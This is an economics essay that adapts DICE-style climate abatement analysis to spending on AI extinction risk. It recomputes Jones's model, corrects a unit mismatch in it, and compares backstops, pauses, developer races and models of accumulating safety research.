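To model AI safety spending like emissions cuts, an economist needs a counterpart for each part of the climate problem. The table pairs DICE with Jones's model, in which people spend money to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction.

| DICE | Jones's model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of carbon dioxide | Probability of extinction | Governments measure emissions, but nobody can measure the probability |
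| Emissions without policy | Risk without safety spending (δ0) | Emissions forecasts start from data, risk estimates from expert judgment |
| Control rate (μ) | Fraction of the mitigable risk removed (m) | Nobody can check m, even afterwards |
| Abatement cost | Safety spending | Slower AI development might also lower the risk, but the model leaves it out |
| Damage from warming | Lives lost | Climate damage is partial, while extinction is final |
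| Social cost of carbon | Value of removing one percentage point of risk | Society may not value its survival as the sum of individual lives |
| Backstop price | None | No finite budget removes all of the mitigable risk |

A country that halves its emissions can see the result in its fuel statistics. A safety programme that halves a 1 percent risk of extinction raises the chance of survival from 99 to 99.5 percent, so survival is almost no evidence that the programme worked. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that climate trends are more predictable than trends in AI, and climate catastrophes more concrete. What counts as an investment in AI safety is also less clear. Most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop AI, whereas people in Jones's model choose only how much to spend.

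Climate policy can also be corrected later. In DICE, warming destroys only part of the world's output, and governments that regret it can still cut emissions faster, whereas extinction leaves nobody to change the policy. Removing one extinction risk also makes removing another more valuable. If the world faces two independent risks of extinction, each of 50 percent, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and removing the other raises it from 50 to 100 percent, which is worth twice as much. In DICE, by contrast, each further cut in emissions prevents less damage than the one before. Jones includes only one risk from AI, so each percentage point removed has the same value.

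Jones prices that percentage point with the value of a statistical life, the roughly $10 million that American agencies use when they judge safety rules. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that this treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, which may not match what societies pay to avoid it. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to lower by 12 in a million the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population within ten years. With 340 million people, that implies about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for lives lost ten years from now. Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because the public finds such small probabilities hard to judge and because countries leave the cost to others, so it may not show that people care little about extinction.

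### Jones's function and its inverse

Jones's equation for the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

Here δ0 is the chance of extinction over the next decade or so if nobody spends anything on safety, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. N people each spend x, and α sets how effective their total spending is. With no spending, the exponential equals 1 and the risk is δ0. As spending grows, the risk falls towards (1 − φ)δ0.

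Jones chooses units in which population and GDP both equal 1, so x is the share of GDP that people spend on safety each year of the period. To set α, he asks what fraction of the mitigable risk would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on it, and his baseline answer is half. One year's GDP is a tenth of what the economy produces in ten years, so e^(−αN/10) = 0.5, which gives αN = 10 × ln 2 = 6.93. The baseline also sets δ0 at 1 percent and φ at 0.5, so spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent.

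This function gives the risk at each budget, while an abatement cost curve gives the budget for each cut. To get from one to the other, note that spending x removes a fraction m = 1 − e^(−αNx) of the mitigable risk. Solving for x gives the cost curve:

x = −ln(1 − m) / (αN)

In the baseline, removing half of the mitigable risk costs 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Each further 10 percent of GDP a year removes half of what remains. Gan uses the same exponential form but applies it to a stock of safety knowledge instead of a yearly budget.

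The marginal cost is the derivative of x with respect to m:

MC = 1 / (αN × (1 − m))

The marginal cost starts at 1/6.93, or 0.144, so the first hundredth of the mitigable risk costs about 0.14 percent of GDP a year to remove. It is twice as high once half of the risk is gone and ten times as high at 90 percent, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1. The DICE curve is also convex, but its marginal cost starts at zero and reaches a finite backstop price.

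### Checking the baseline result

Jones finds the best budget by setting marginal cost equal to marginal benefit. In his first-order condition, c is consumption, u′(c) is the value of one more unit of it, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more unit of spending, and V is the discounted value of the life that people stand to lose:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Jones assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises as people get poorer, in proportion to 1/c², where c is consumption. People consume the 1 − x that they don't spend on safety, so the left side is 1/(1 − x)².

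For V, he starts from $10 million, which is about 180 times the yearly consumption of an average American. That figure is for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. Extinction would come after ten years, when 30 of them remain, so he takes three quarters of it and discounts by 1 percent a year. The result is 180 × 0.75 × 0.99^10, or 122. The condition becomes

1/(1 − x)² = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × e^(−6.93x)

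where 0.005 is the mitigable risk, φδ0. At x = 0.158, both sides equal about 1.41. This matches Jones's answer of 15.8 percent of GDP a year. The exponential is then 0.334, so the spending removes two thirds of the mitigable risk and lowers the total risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

### A mismatch between years and decades

The arithmetic reproduces Jones's result, but the recommended budget costs more than it is worth. Yearly consumption is about $56,000 per person, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $88,000. That spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $7.5 million per life, or about $6.8 million after discounting, the reduction is worth about $23,000.

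The cause is a mismatch of units. The 122 in the equation is a number of years of consumption, but the 6.93 is based on people spending the share x in each of ten years. The equation therefore includes the full benefit but only one year of the cost. Jones avoids this mistake in his introduction, where he converts a willingness to pay of about one year's GDP to 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades. By the same reasoning, removing all of the mitigable risk in the baseline is worth 0.005 × 122 = 0.61 years of GDP, or about 6 percent a year for ten years, which is well below 15.8 percent.

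Counting all ten years of cost multiplies the left side of the condition by ten, if we ignore discounting within the decade. At zero spending, the left side is 10 and the right side is 4.23, so even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. The best budget in the baseline is therefore zero.

A higher risk can still justify large budgets. The equation multiplies the risk by the value of life, so a risk ten times as high exactly offsets the correction.

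| Risk without spending | Best budget in Jones's equation | Best budget with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | not shown | 8.3% |
| 10% | not shown | 15.8% |

With the units matched, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, well above that threshold. Jones also considers giving some weight to future generations, which triples V. At a risk of 1 percent, his equation then recommends spending 29.5 percent of GDP, but the corrected figure is 2.7 percent. The unit mismatch also affects his simulations, because they use the same equation, and his slides from August 2025 repeat the original results.

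### The price of the first unit

The correction changes the value of safety but not the cost curve. Whether the best budget is zero depends on the curve's starting price.

Let W be the value of removing all mitigable risk, as a share of GDP over the whole period. Jones's equation uses W = 0.61 in the baseline, which with matched units corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. The marginal cost on his curve starts at 0.144, so the best budget is zero if W is below that. Jones gives the example of a mitigable share one-fifth as large, which lowers W to 0.122 and the best budget to zero.

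A curve shaped like the one in DICE gives a different answer. Suppose the cost of removing a fraction m is θ1 × m^2.6, and choose θ1 so that the curve passes through Jones's baseline point, where 15.8 percent of GDP removes 66.6 percent of the mitigable risk:

θ1 = 0.158 / 0.666^2.6 = 0.158 / 0.348 = 0.454

Removing all mitigable risk would cost about 45 percent of GDP a year. The two curves are close in the middle of the range but far apart near the ends.

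| Mitigable risk removed | Cost on Jones's curve (share of GDP) | Cost on the DICE-type curve (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 67% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 33% | 35% |
| 99% | 66% | 44% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 45% |

Now take W = 0.122, the case in which Jones's curve gives zero. Leaving aside the rising value of a dollar as people get poorer, the best m is where the marginal cost equals W:

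2.6 × 0.454 × m^1.6 = 0.122

This gives m = 0.24, and the cost is 0.454 × 0.24^2.6, or about 1.1 percent of GDP. Spending this little makes people hardly any poorer, so including that effect barely changes the answer. The next table does include it.

| W compared with Jones's baseline | Risk without spending, with matched units | Best budget, Jones's curve | Best budget, DICE-type curve |
|---|---|---|---|
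| Same | 10% | 15.8% of GDP | 10.7% of GDP |
| Half | 5% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| A quarter | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| A fifth | 2% | 0 | 1.1% |
| A tenth | 1% | 0 | 0.4% |

On Jones's curve, the recommended budget falls from 8.3 percent of GDP to zero as the risk falls from 5 to 2 percent. On the DICE-type curve, it falls gradually and never reaches zero. At a risk of 1 percent, the recommended budget is therefore 0.4 percent of GDP on the DICE-type curve and zero on Jones's, even though spending 15.8 percent of GDP would reduce risk by the same amount on both.

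There is little evidence for either starting price. Jones set α by asking what spending a whole year's GDP would do, which is very weak evidence about the effect of the first billion dollars. Even 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years would remove about 0.02 percent of the mitigable risk on Jones's curve and about 2.5 percent on the DICE-type curve. A modeller advising on budgets of a few billion dollars therefore needs evidence about programmes of that size.

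### Safety output raised to a power

A third form of the equation comes from an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019. It covers existential risk in general and makes economic growth itself a source of danger:

hazard = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the world's output of consumer goods, and H is its output of safety goods, such as pollution control or protective equipment for laboratories. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponent ε determines how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β determines how strongly safety output lowers it. Both outputs are totals, not amounts per person, because the danger of nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist.

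If consumption stays the same, halving the hazard takes 2^(1/β) times as much safety output. Society has to double its safety output if β is 1 and quadruple it if β is 0.5, but needs only 41 percent more if β is 2. Each further halving multiplies the requirement by the same factor, whereas on Jones's curve each halving of the mitigable risk adds the same amount. Suppose society starts out spending 1 percent of GDP on safety, β is 1, and safety output rises in proportion to spending. Four successive halvings then raise spending to 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent of GDP. On Jones's curve, each halving would add 10 percent of GDP.

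The exponent β is an elasticity, the percentage fall in the hazard from 1 percent more safety output. It is constant in Aschenbrenner's equation but changes with the budget in Jones's, where it starts at zero, reaches 0.275 at the budget of 15.8 percent, and eventually falls as the mitigable risk runs out. If a modeller used the 0.275 from Jones's baseline as a constant β, halving the remaining risk would appear to take about 12 times as much safety output. In Jones's function, no budget could halve the remaining risk, because spending has no effect on half of the original risk.

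Under the power law, the best safety budget is also never zero. As safety output approaches zero, the modelled hazard grows without limit, so the first unit of safety is always worth buying. Like the zero starting price in DICE, this result follows from the choice of function. It isn't based on data, since nobody has observed a world with no safety measures.

### Growth and the two exponents

In the equation, the hazard rises with consumption, so the same amount of safety output provides less security in a larger economy. If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). With ε at 1 and β at 0.5, it rises by 41 percent, and keeping it steady would require quadrupling safety output each time consumption doubles. If β is larger than ε, the hazard falls towards zero even if society never raises the share of its resources it devotes to safety. If ε is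 much larger than β and research has steeply diminishing returns, Aschenbrenner finds that a catastrophe eventually happens whatever society does.

Such a strong conclusion requires the exponents to stay constant for centuries, and there is little reason to expect that. Safety technology that is weak today could become powerful later, in which case someone who estimated β from past data would wrongly conclude that survival was impossible. People could also switch to less dangerous products, which would lower ε without reducing consumption. The comparison of ε with β decides the outcome largely because the equation includes no other factors.

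The link between risk and consumption is also open to question. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, and that without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. The blog post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends tying risk to production, but calls this a speculative judgment and asks whether nuclear weapons really resemble a consumer good. The distinction matters for AI because a company can create danger by training a more capable system before anyone consumes anything it produces.

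Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the equation in their 2024 version, and they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. In the new version,

hazard = δ̄ × A^a × k^b

where A is the level of technology and k is the share of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. More advanced technology now raises the hazard directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also prove their main results for a wider class of functions whose exponents can change. One condition remains, which is that giving up consumption must be able to offset the danger from new technology. With constant exponents, this means that b has to be larger than a. If it isn't, the only escape from catastrophe is for consumption to fall to zero, which they regard as the destruction of civilisation by other means.

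The new equation, rewritten as a cost curve, resembles Jones's at the start of the curve. Giving up a share s of possible consumption multiplies the hazard by (1 − s)^b. If b is 2, their illustrative value, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by about 2 percent, and halving the hazard requires giving up 29 percent. The first unit of safety again has a positive price, so spending nothing can again be the best policy. In their simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, yet the best policy is to give up nothing for roughly another 25 years.

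Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature potentially unappealing. They note that changing the function near zero spending would remove it without affecting how policy and risk behave in the long run. The price of the first unit therefore does not affect whether long-term survival is possible in their model, but it can determine whether a government using the model would spend anything on safety next year.

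## Whether AI risk has a backstop

In a climate model, the backstop caps the marginal cost of abatement, because nobody has to pay more than its price to avoid a ton of emissions. This limits the total cost, which in DICE-2023 is about 11 percent of world output in 2020. The backstop also guarantees that emissions can reach zero.

For AI, the candidates are a technical method that makes advanced systems safe, a decision not to build them, and a pause.

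### A method that makes advanced systems safe

The closest match to a clean power station would be a reliably safe method of building advanced AI with a known extra cost. If AI development takes 2 percent of GDP and the safe method adds 30 percent to that, the backstop would cost 0.6 percent of GDP a year. At Jones's value of life, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years, so society should buy the method even if it cost several times the estimate.

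Whether the method works matters much more. Developers would have to know that it works on systems more capable than any they have tested, and that it keeps working once millions of people use those systems. If it has a 10 percent chance of failing without anyone noticing, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe falls only to 1 percent.

No backstop price exists for AI risk today, because AI has no equivalent of the energy models behind the backstop price in DICE. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but says it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

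### Not building the system

Society can also avoid the risk from a dangerous system by not building or using it, but it then gives up the system's benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking for an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year.

The answer depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the middle case, a person's well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Jones discounts future well-being by 1 percent a year and assumes that another 1 percent of people die each year, which makes 2 percent in total. Adding up all future years gives

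without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

One unit is worth about a year of today's consumption, so each person loses the equivalent of 16.7 years of consumption if the AI isn't built. Using it is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent.

If AI also halved the death rate, the 0.02 in the second line would become 0.015 and the total would rise to 458. Not building it would then mean losing 133 years of consumption, and the acceptable risk would be 29 percent. Longer lives raise the total so much because they add whole years of well-being, while extra consumption adds little to a year that is already worth 6 out of a possible 7.

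| What AI brings | Low risk aversion (1.01) | Middle (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Giving more weight to future generations can move these limits in either direction. With unlimited consumption and the middle level of risk aversion, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, and raises it from 30 to 91 percent if it does. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, which could justify lower limits.

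The forgone benefit sets a ceiling on safety spending, because a society should do without AI if making it safe would cost more than that benefit. Giving up a share x of consumption for ten years lowers well-being by about 10 × (1/(1 − x) − 1) units, ignoring discounting and growth within the decade. This loss equals the forgone benefit of 16.7 units when x is 62.5 percent, well above any budget that Jones recommends. If AI raised growth only from 2 to 3 percent, the ceiling would be 33 percent and the acceptable risk 1.5 percent.

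How long society should run AI also depends on how fast the economy would grow without it. In a simpler model by Jones, growth stops when society switches the AI off. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* changes this model to allow 2 percent growth without AI. In one case, this cuts the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

Economists can at least estimate the price of not building an AI system as a backstop, but their estimates vary widely. Not building it also removes only the danger from that system. It doesn't remove the danger from systems already in use, or other risks that AI might have helped to reduce.

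### A pause

A pause gives up less, because it delays the benefits instead of forgoing them. In the middle case above, delaying AI by one year costs about 0.65 years of consumption, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would halve the death rate, a year's delay costs about 2.9 years of consumption and has to lower the risk by more than 0.6 points.

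How much a pause protects depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes state hazard, the danger from using a system of a given capability, from step hazard, the danger from advancing to a more capable one. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

The timing of the pause therefore matters. Gan's scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent, and Gan assumes that half of the hazard is state hazard. With Gan's values, if developers stopped for good at the start while safety research continued at its usual pace, there would still be about a 3 percent chance that the systems already in use would cause a catastrophe. If developers stopped halfway up the capability scale, around month 15,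 the chance would be about 46 percent, because a more capable system is more dangerous to keep running.

A pause is thus a partial backstop, and a better one if it comes early. Removing the state hazard as well would require taking the systems out of use and giving up their benefits.

### A risk that no spending removes

Jones's spending model assumes there is no backstop, because a share 1 − φ of the risk remains however much society spends. Jones does not say what this remainder consists of. It could include failures that no test would reveal, or systems built by people whom the budget does not reach. The simulations draw φ uniformly between 0 and 1, which reflects how little anyone knows about its value.

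The table below shows the effect of φ when the risk without spending is 10 percent and the calculation counts all ten years of cost. The last row follows from Jones's result for doubled risk, because φ and the initial risk affect the best budget only through their product.

| Mitigable share φ | Best budget (share of GDP) | Risk left | Lowest risk that spending can approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 9.3% | 8% |
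| 0.5 | 15.8% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 20.8% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Even when φ = 1, there is no backstop, because the risk approaches zero without reaching it. Lowering the risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would cost about 66 percent of GDP a year.

With φ below 1, some safety standards are impossible to meet. If a government wants the risk below 1 percent and φ is 0.5, no budget is large enough. The model can then only be used to find the point where further spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. It can't be used to justify leaving the system unbuilt, because it assumes that someone will build it.

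Combining Jones's two models fills this gap. Jones suggests that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both models can use the same middle value for risk aversion. At that value, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if AI brings 10 percent growth but does not lengthen lives. With φ at 0.5, even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 5 percent, so society should not build the system. With φ at 0.8, the best budget leaves a risk of 3.9 percent, which is acceptable even though the safety spending lowers the limit to about 4.1 percent. The value of φ can therefore determine whether society should build the system at all, as well as how much it should spend on making it safe.

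### When some developers do not join

DICE reaches zero emissions at the backstop price only if every country takes part, an assumption that Barrage and Nordhaus call "optimistic in the extreme". They ask whether climate policy will cover 90 percent of emissions or 30 percent. On the DICE cost curve, cutting world emissions by 25 percent costs 18 percent more with 90 percent coverage than with full participation. With 30 percent coverage, the participants have to cut their own emissions by 83 percent, and the total cost is almost seven times as high as with full participation.

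Countries that take part in abatement can at least offset some of the others' emissions by cutting more of their own or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. A careful AI developer can publish its safety methods, but it cannot remove the danger from a rival's system.

Competition also affects how much safety a developer wants to buy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. With more firms in the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to lose from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would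 harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. To estimate how far competition moves the companies from what they would choose together, Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same share for all three and maximises their combined payoff.

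Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. The chance of losing the prize adds another 0.075. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0825, which is 33 times the reduction the common rule requires.

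That ratio depends on the scenario. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. If the race carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the ratio falls to about 7.

| Who slows down | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% |
| One company, if its rivals do not react | 61% |
| One company, with its rivals' reaction | 57% |
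| All three, under the common rule | 6% |

When one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls about a quarter as much as it does under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful and expect competitors to slow down in response to a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals may even speed up if the prize is small compared with what they would have without winning.

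Spending more on safety does not solve the problem either. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies would also race faster. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be about 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

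Agreements to slow down are hard to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two evenly matched firms cannot permanently sustain a joint slowdown when the hazard is low. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when risk is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop, and if they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first.

Countries face a similar problem. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a one-year pause lowers the global risk from 80 percent to 29 percent if the leading country pauses alone, and to 27 percent if the leader and follower pause together. But the follower catches up after 12 months, so only a joint pause can safely last longer. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent if the danger ends once the first country completes its development, but the risk is 79 percent if the follower carries on to the same level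 with weaker safety research.

A joint pause also becomes harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps growing. A country that cheats could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in less than 6 months after two years. In Gan's example, the countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

A budget for one company or country therefore needs a lower φ than a budget for the world. If a third of the hazard comes from developers whom the budget cannot influence, φ can be at most two thirds, even if the safety methods work perfectly.

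### Stating the end point

A modeller should state the share of the risk that spending can remove, whether a backstop exists and at what price, and who has to take part. The modeller should then run the model with and without the backstop.

Jones's curve with φ = 1 can be extended with a backstop, a safe method that can replace any part of the remaining risk reduction at a price equivalent to 50 percent of GDP a year for removing the whole risk. If the risk without spending is 10 percent, the backstop raises the best budget from 23 to 32 percent of GDP and cuts the remaining risk from 2 percent to zero, so the recommendation depends on a technology that nobody has built. If the risk without spending is 5 percent, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP with or without the backstop, because ordinary safety spending stops being worthwhile before its marginal cost reaches the backstop price.

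## Treating safety research as knowledge that accumulates

In DICE, past emissions cuts do not affect the cost of today's cuts. Jones's function for AI risk has a similar limit. It covers a single period, so safety spending buys protection once. But a method for testing one AI system may still work on later systems.

Suppose a developer will use three AI systems in turn, each more capable than the last. Without safety research, the systems would add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to the cumulative hazard. The developer can afford one research programme, which halves the hazard.

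| When the research happens | Hazard removed if it protects only the current system | Hazard removed if it also protects later systems |
|---|---|---|
| With the first system | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| With the second | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With the third | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A safety research programme is worth most at the start if its results carry over to later systems, even though the first system is the least dangerous. If the research protects only the current system, the developer should wait for the most dangerous one.

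### Knowledge, hazard and computing power

Gan models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows each month according to

monthly growth in S = σ × y(s)

It lowers the hazard according to

hazard = hazard without safety research × e^(−S)

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The yield σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds when this share is 5 percent, and the multiplier y adjusts this yield for other shares. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard of every later system. In Gan's scenario σ is 0.086, so a month of research at the 5 percent share cuts that hazard by 8.3 percent.

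The multiplier is

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

The first half needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer also learns by studying the systems its customers use. The second half rises with the square root of the share.

| Share of computing power for safety | Learning speed | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
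| 100% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 100 percent thus makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast. The multiplier also depends on the share of computing power, not the amount. Total computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a constant share adds the same protection each month while using more and more chips.

These numbers are judgments. Gan chose the yield so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project, but Gan assumed that the project's proposed cap on risk could be treated as such a pause. The square root and the half that needs no computing power are also assumptions. If the project had put the lower figure at 60 percent, the same calculation would give a monthly reduction of 3.6 percent instead of 8.3.

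### How long it takes to meet a safety standard

In this model, a limit on the hazard sets a minimum amount of research time. Without any safety research, the final system in the scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from its use alone, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The regulator's ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so research has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57. To do that, knowledge must reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which halves the hazard 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is 17.2 months before rounding.

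Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay because a rival would need about a year to catch up, for a total of 30 months. Reaching the ceiling takes 17.2 months in the scenario, which is 57 percent of 30. The regulator can therefore promise both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as in the scenario. With a monthly reduction of 3.6 percent, it could not keep both promises.

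The 0.57 is a minimum because it leaves no computing power for building the final system. Gan also describes a policy that leaves some, in which the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months. Its total computing power quadruples meanwhile, so it can then develop AI at the original pace with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that productivity, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

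Lowering the ceiling by a factor of ten would raise the minimum time from 17 months to only 27, because each halving of the hazard takes as long as the one before. In energy, however, evidence from Popp and from Coppens and colleagues suggests that progress gets harder. If each halving of the AI hazard took 20 percent longer than the last, meeting the original ceiling would take about 28 months instead of 17.

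Gan's equation also has no counterpart to Jones's mitigable share φ, so enough research can remove almost all of the hazard. The ceiling is only 1.7 percent of the final system's unprotected hazard. If a larger share than that were impossible to remove through research, the hazard would stay above the ceiling no matter how long the research continued.

### Early research at customers' expense

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how much a developer can increase protection without slowing down. At full speed, 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. A regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months, or about two months of service. The developer moves the computing power this frees to safety research, and every new system still arrives on its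 original date.

| Safety share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Better timing accounts for about 7 of the 24 percentage points. Early research protects against more of the hazard still to come. Customers also lose less, because the early systems are less useful and the developer has less computing power to divert from serving them.

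If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by about 49 percent in both cases, although the drop from 75 to 51 percent looks larger. Anyone applying the result to another forecast should therefore use the proportional cut in cumulative hazard, not the 24-point drop in risk.

Gan repeats the calculation for larger losses of service. Converting the results to cumulative hazard gives something close to an abatement cost curve for AI risk. The last column assumes that once development ends, customers can use the computing power previously used for capability research.

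| Services that customers give up | Hazard removed if only customers pay | Hazard removed if capability research may also slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 49% | 49% |
| 34.5% | 68% | 70% |
| 69.1% | 74% | 83% |

The curve is strongly convex. Giving up the first 11.5 percent of services achieves almost half of the possible reduction, while doubling the share given up from 34.5 to 69.1 percent adds only 6 points if all the computing power comes from customers. Slowing capability research helps more at large budgets, because customers then have little computing power left to give up. The table depends on the yield Gan assumes for safety research, so every entry is too high if that research is less productive.

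### When later research is better

Stronger AI systems may be better at safety research, which is a reason to wait for them. Old results may also lose their value as systems change. In the example with three systems, suppose half the stock of knowledge becomes useless each time a new system arrives. The programme then removes 0.17 of the hazard if it comes with the first system, 0.22 with the second and 0.20 with the third, so the second is now the best time.

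Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety. Afterwards, development continues at its original pace.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
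| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Rising productivity alone does not change the best date, partly because a year of research at the start already removes 89 percent of later hazard, leaving little for more productive research to remove.

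When safety knowledge fades, the remaining risk roughly doubles, from 15 to about 30 percent, and choosing the best date to pause lowers it by at most 3 percentage points. For a budget decision, evidence on whether today's safety methods work on much stronger systems would therefore be more useful than knowing exactly when to pause.

Pausing also becomes dangerous once the current system is powerful, because the state hazard continues during a pause. A one-month pause at the start of the scenario, with the usual 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety, adds about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard and removes 0.119 from the hazard still ahead. From about month 16, such a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

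A ceiling on the monthly hazard can change the best date. With tripled productivity and fading knowledge, no 12-month pause of this kind can meet the scenario's own ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the research is too weak and its results fade too much to protect the final systems. If it starts later, the developer has already broken the ceiling. The regulator would choose month 13.5, although month 9.2 gives a lower total risk. The constraint determines the recommendation, as the cap on emissions cuts does in DICE-2023.

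The case for diverting computing power from customers to early safety research is harder to overturn. Over the scenario, a given amount of computing power becomes about three times as valuable to customers because the systems improve. Gan shows that safety research's share should never rise relative to the customers' share unless the research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the same period. Even that might not be enough, since there is less hazard left for late research to remove.

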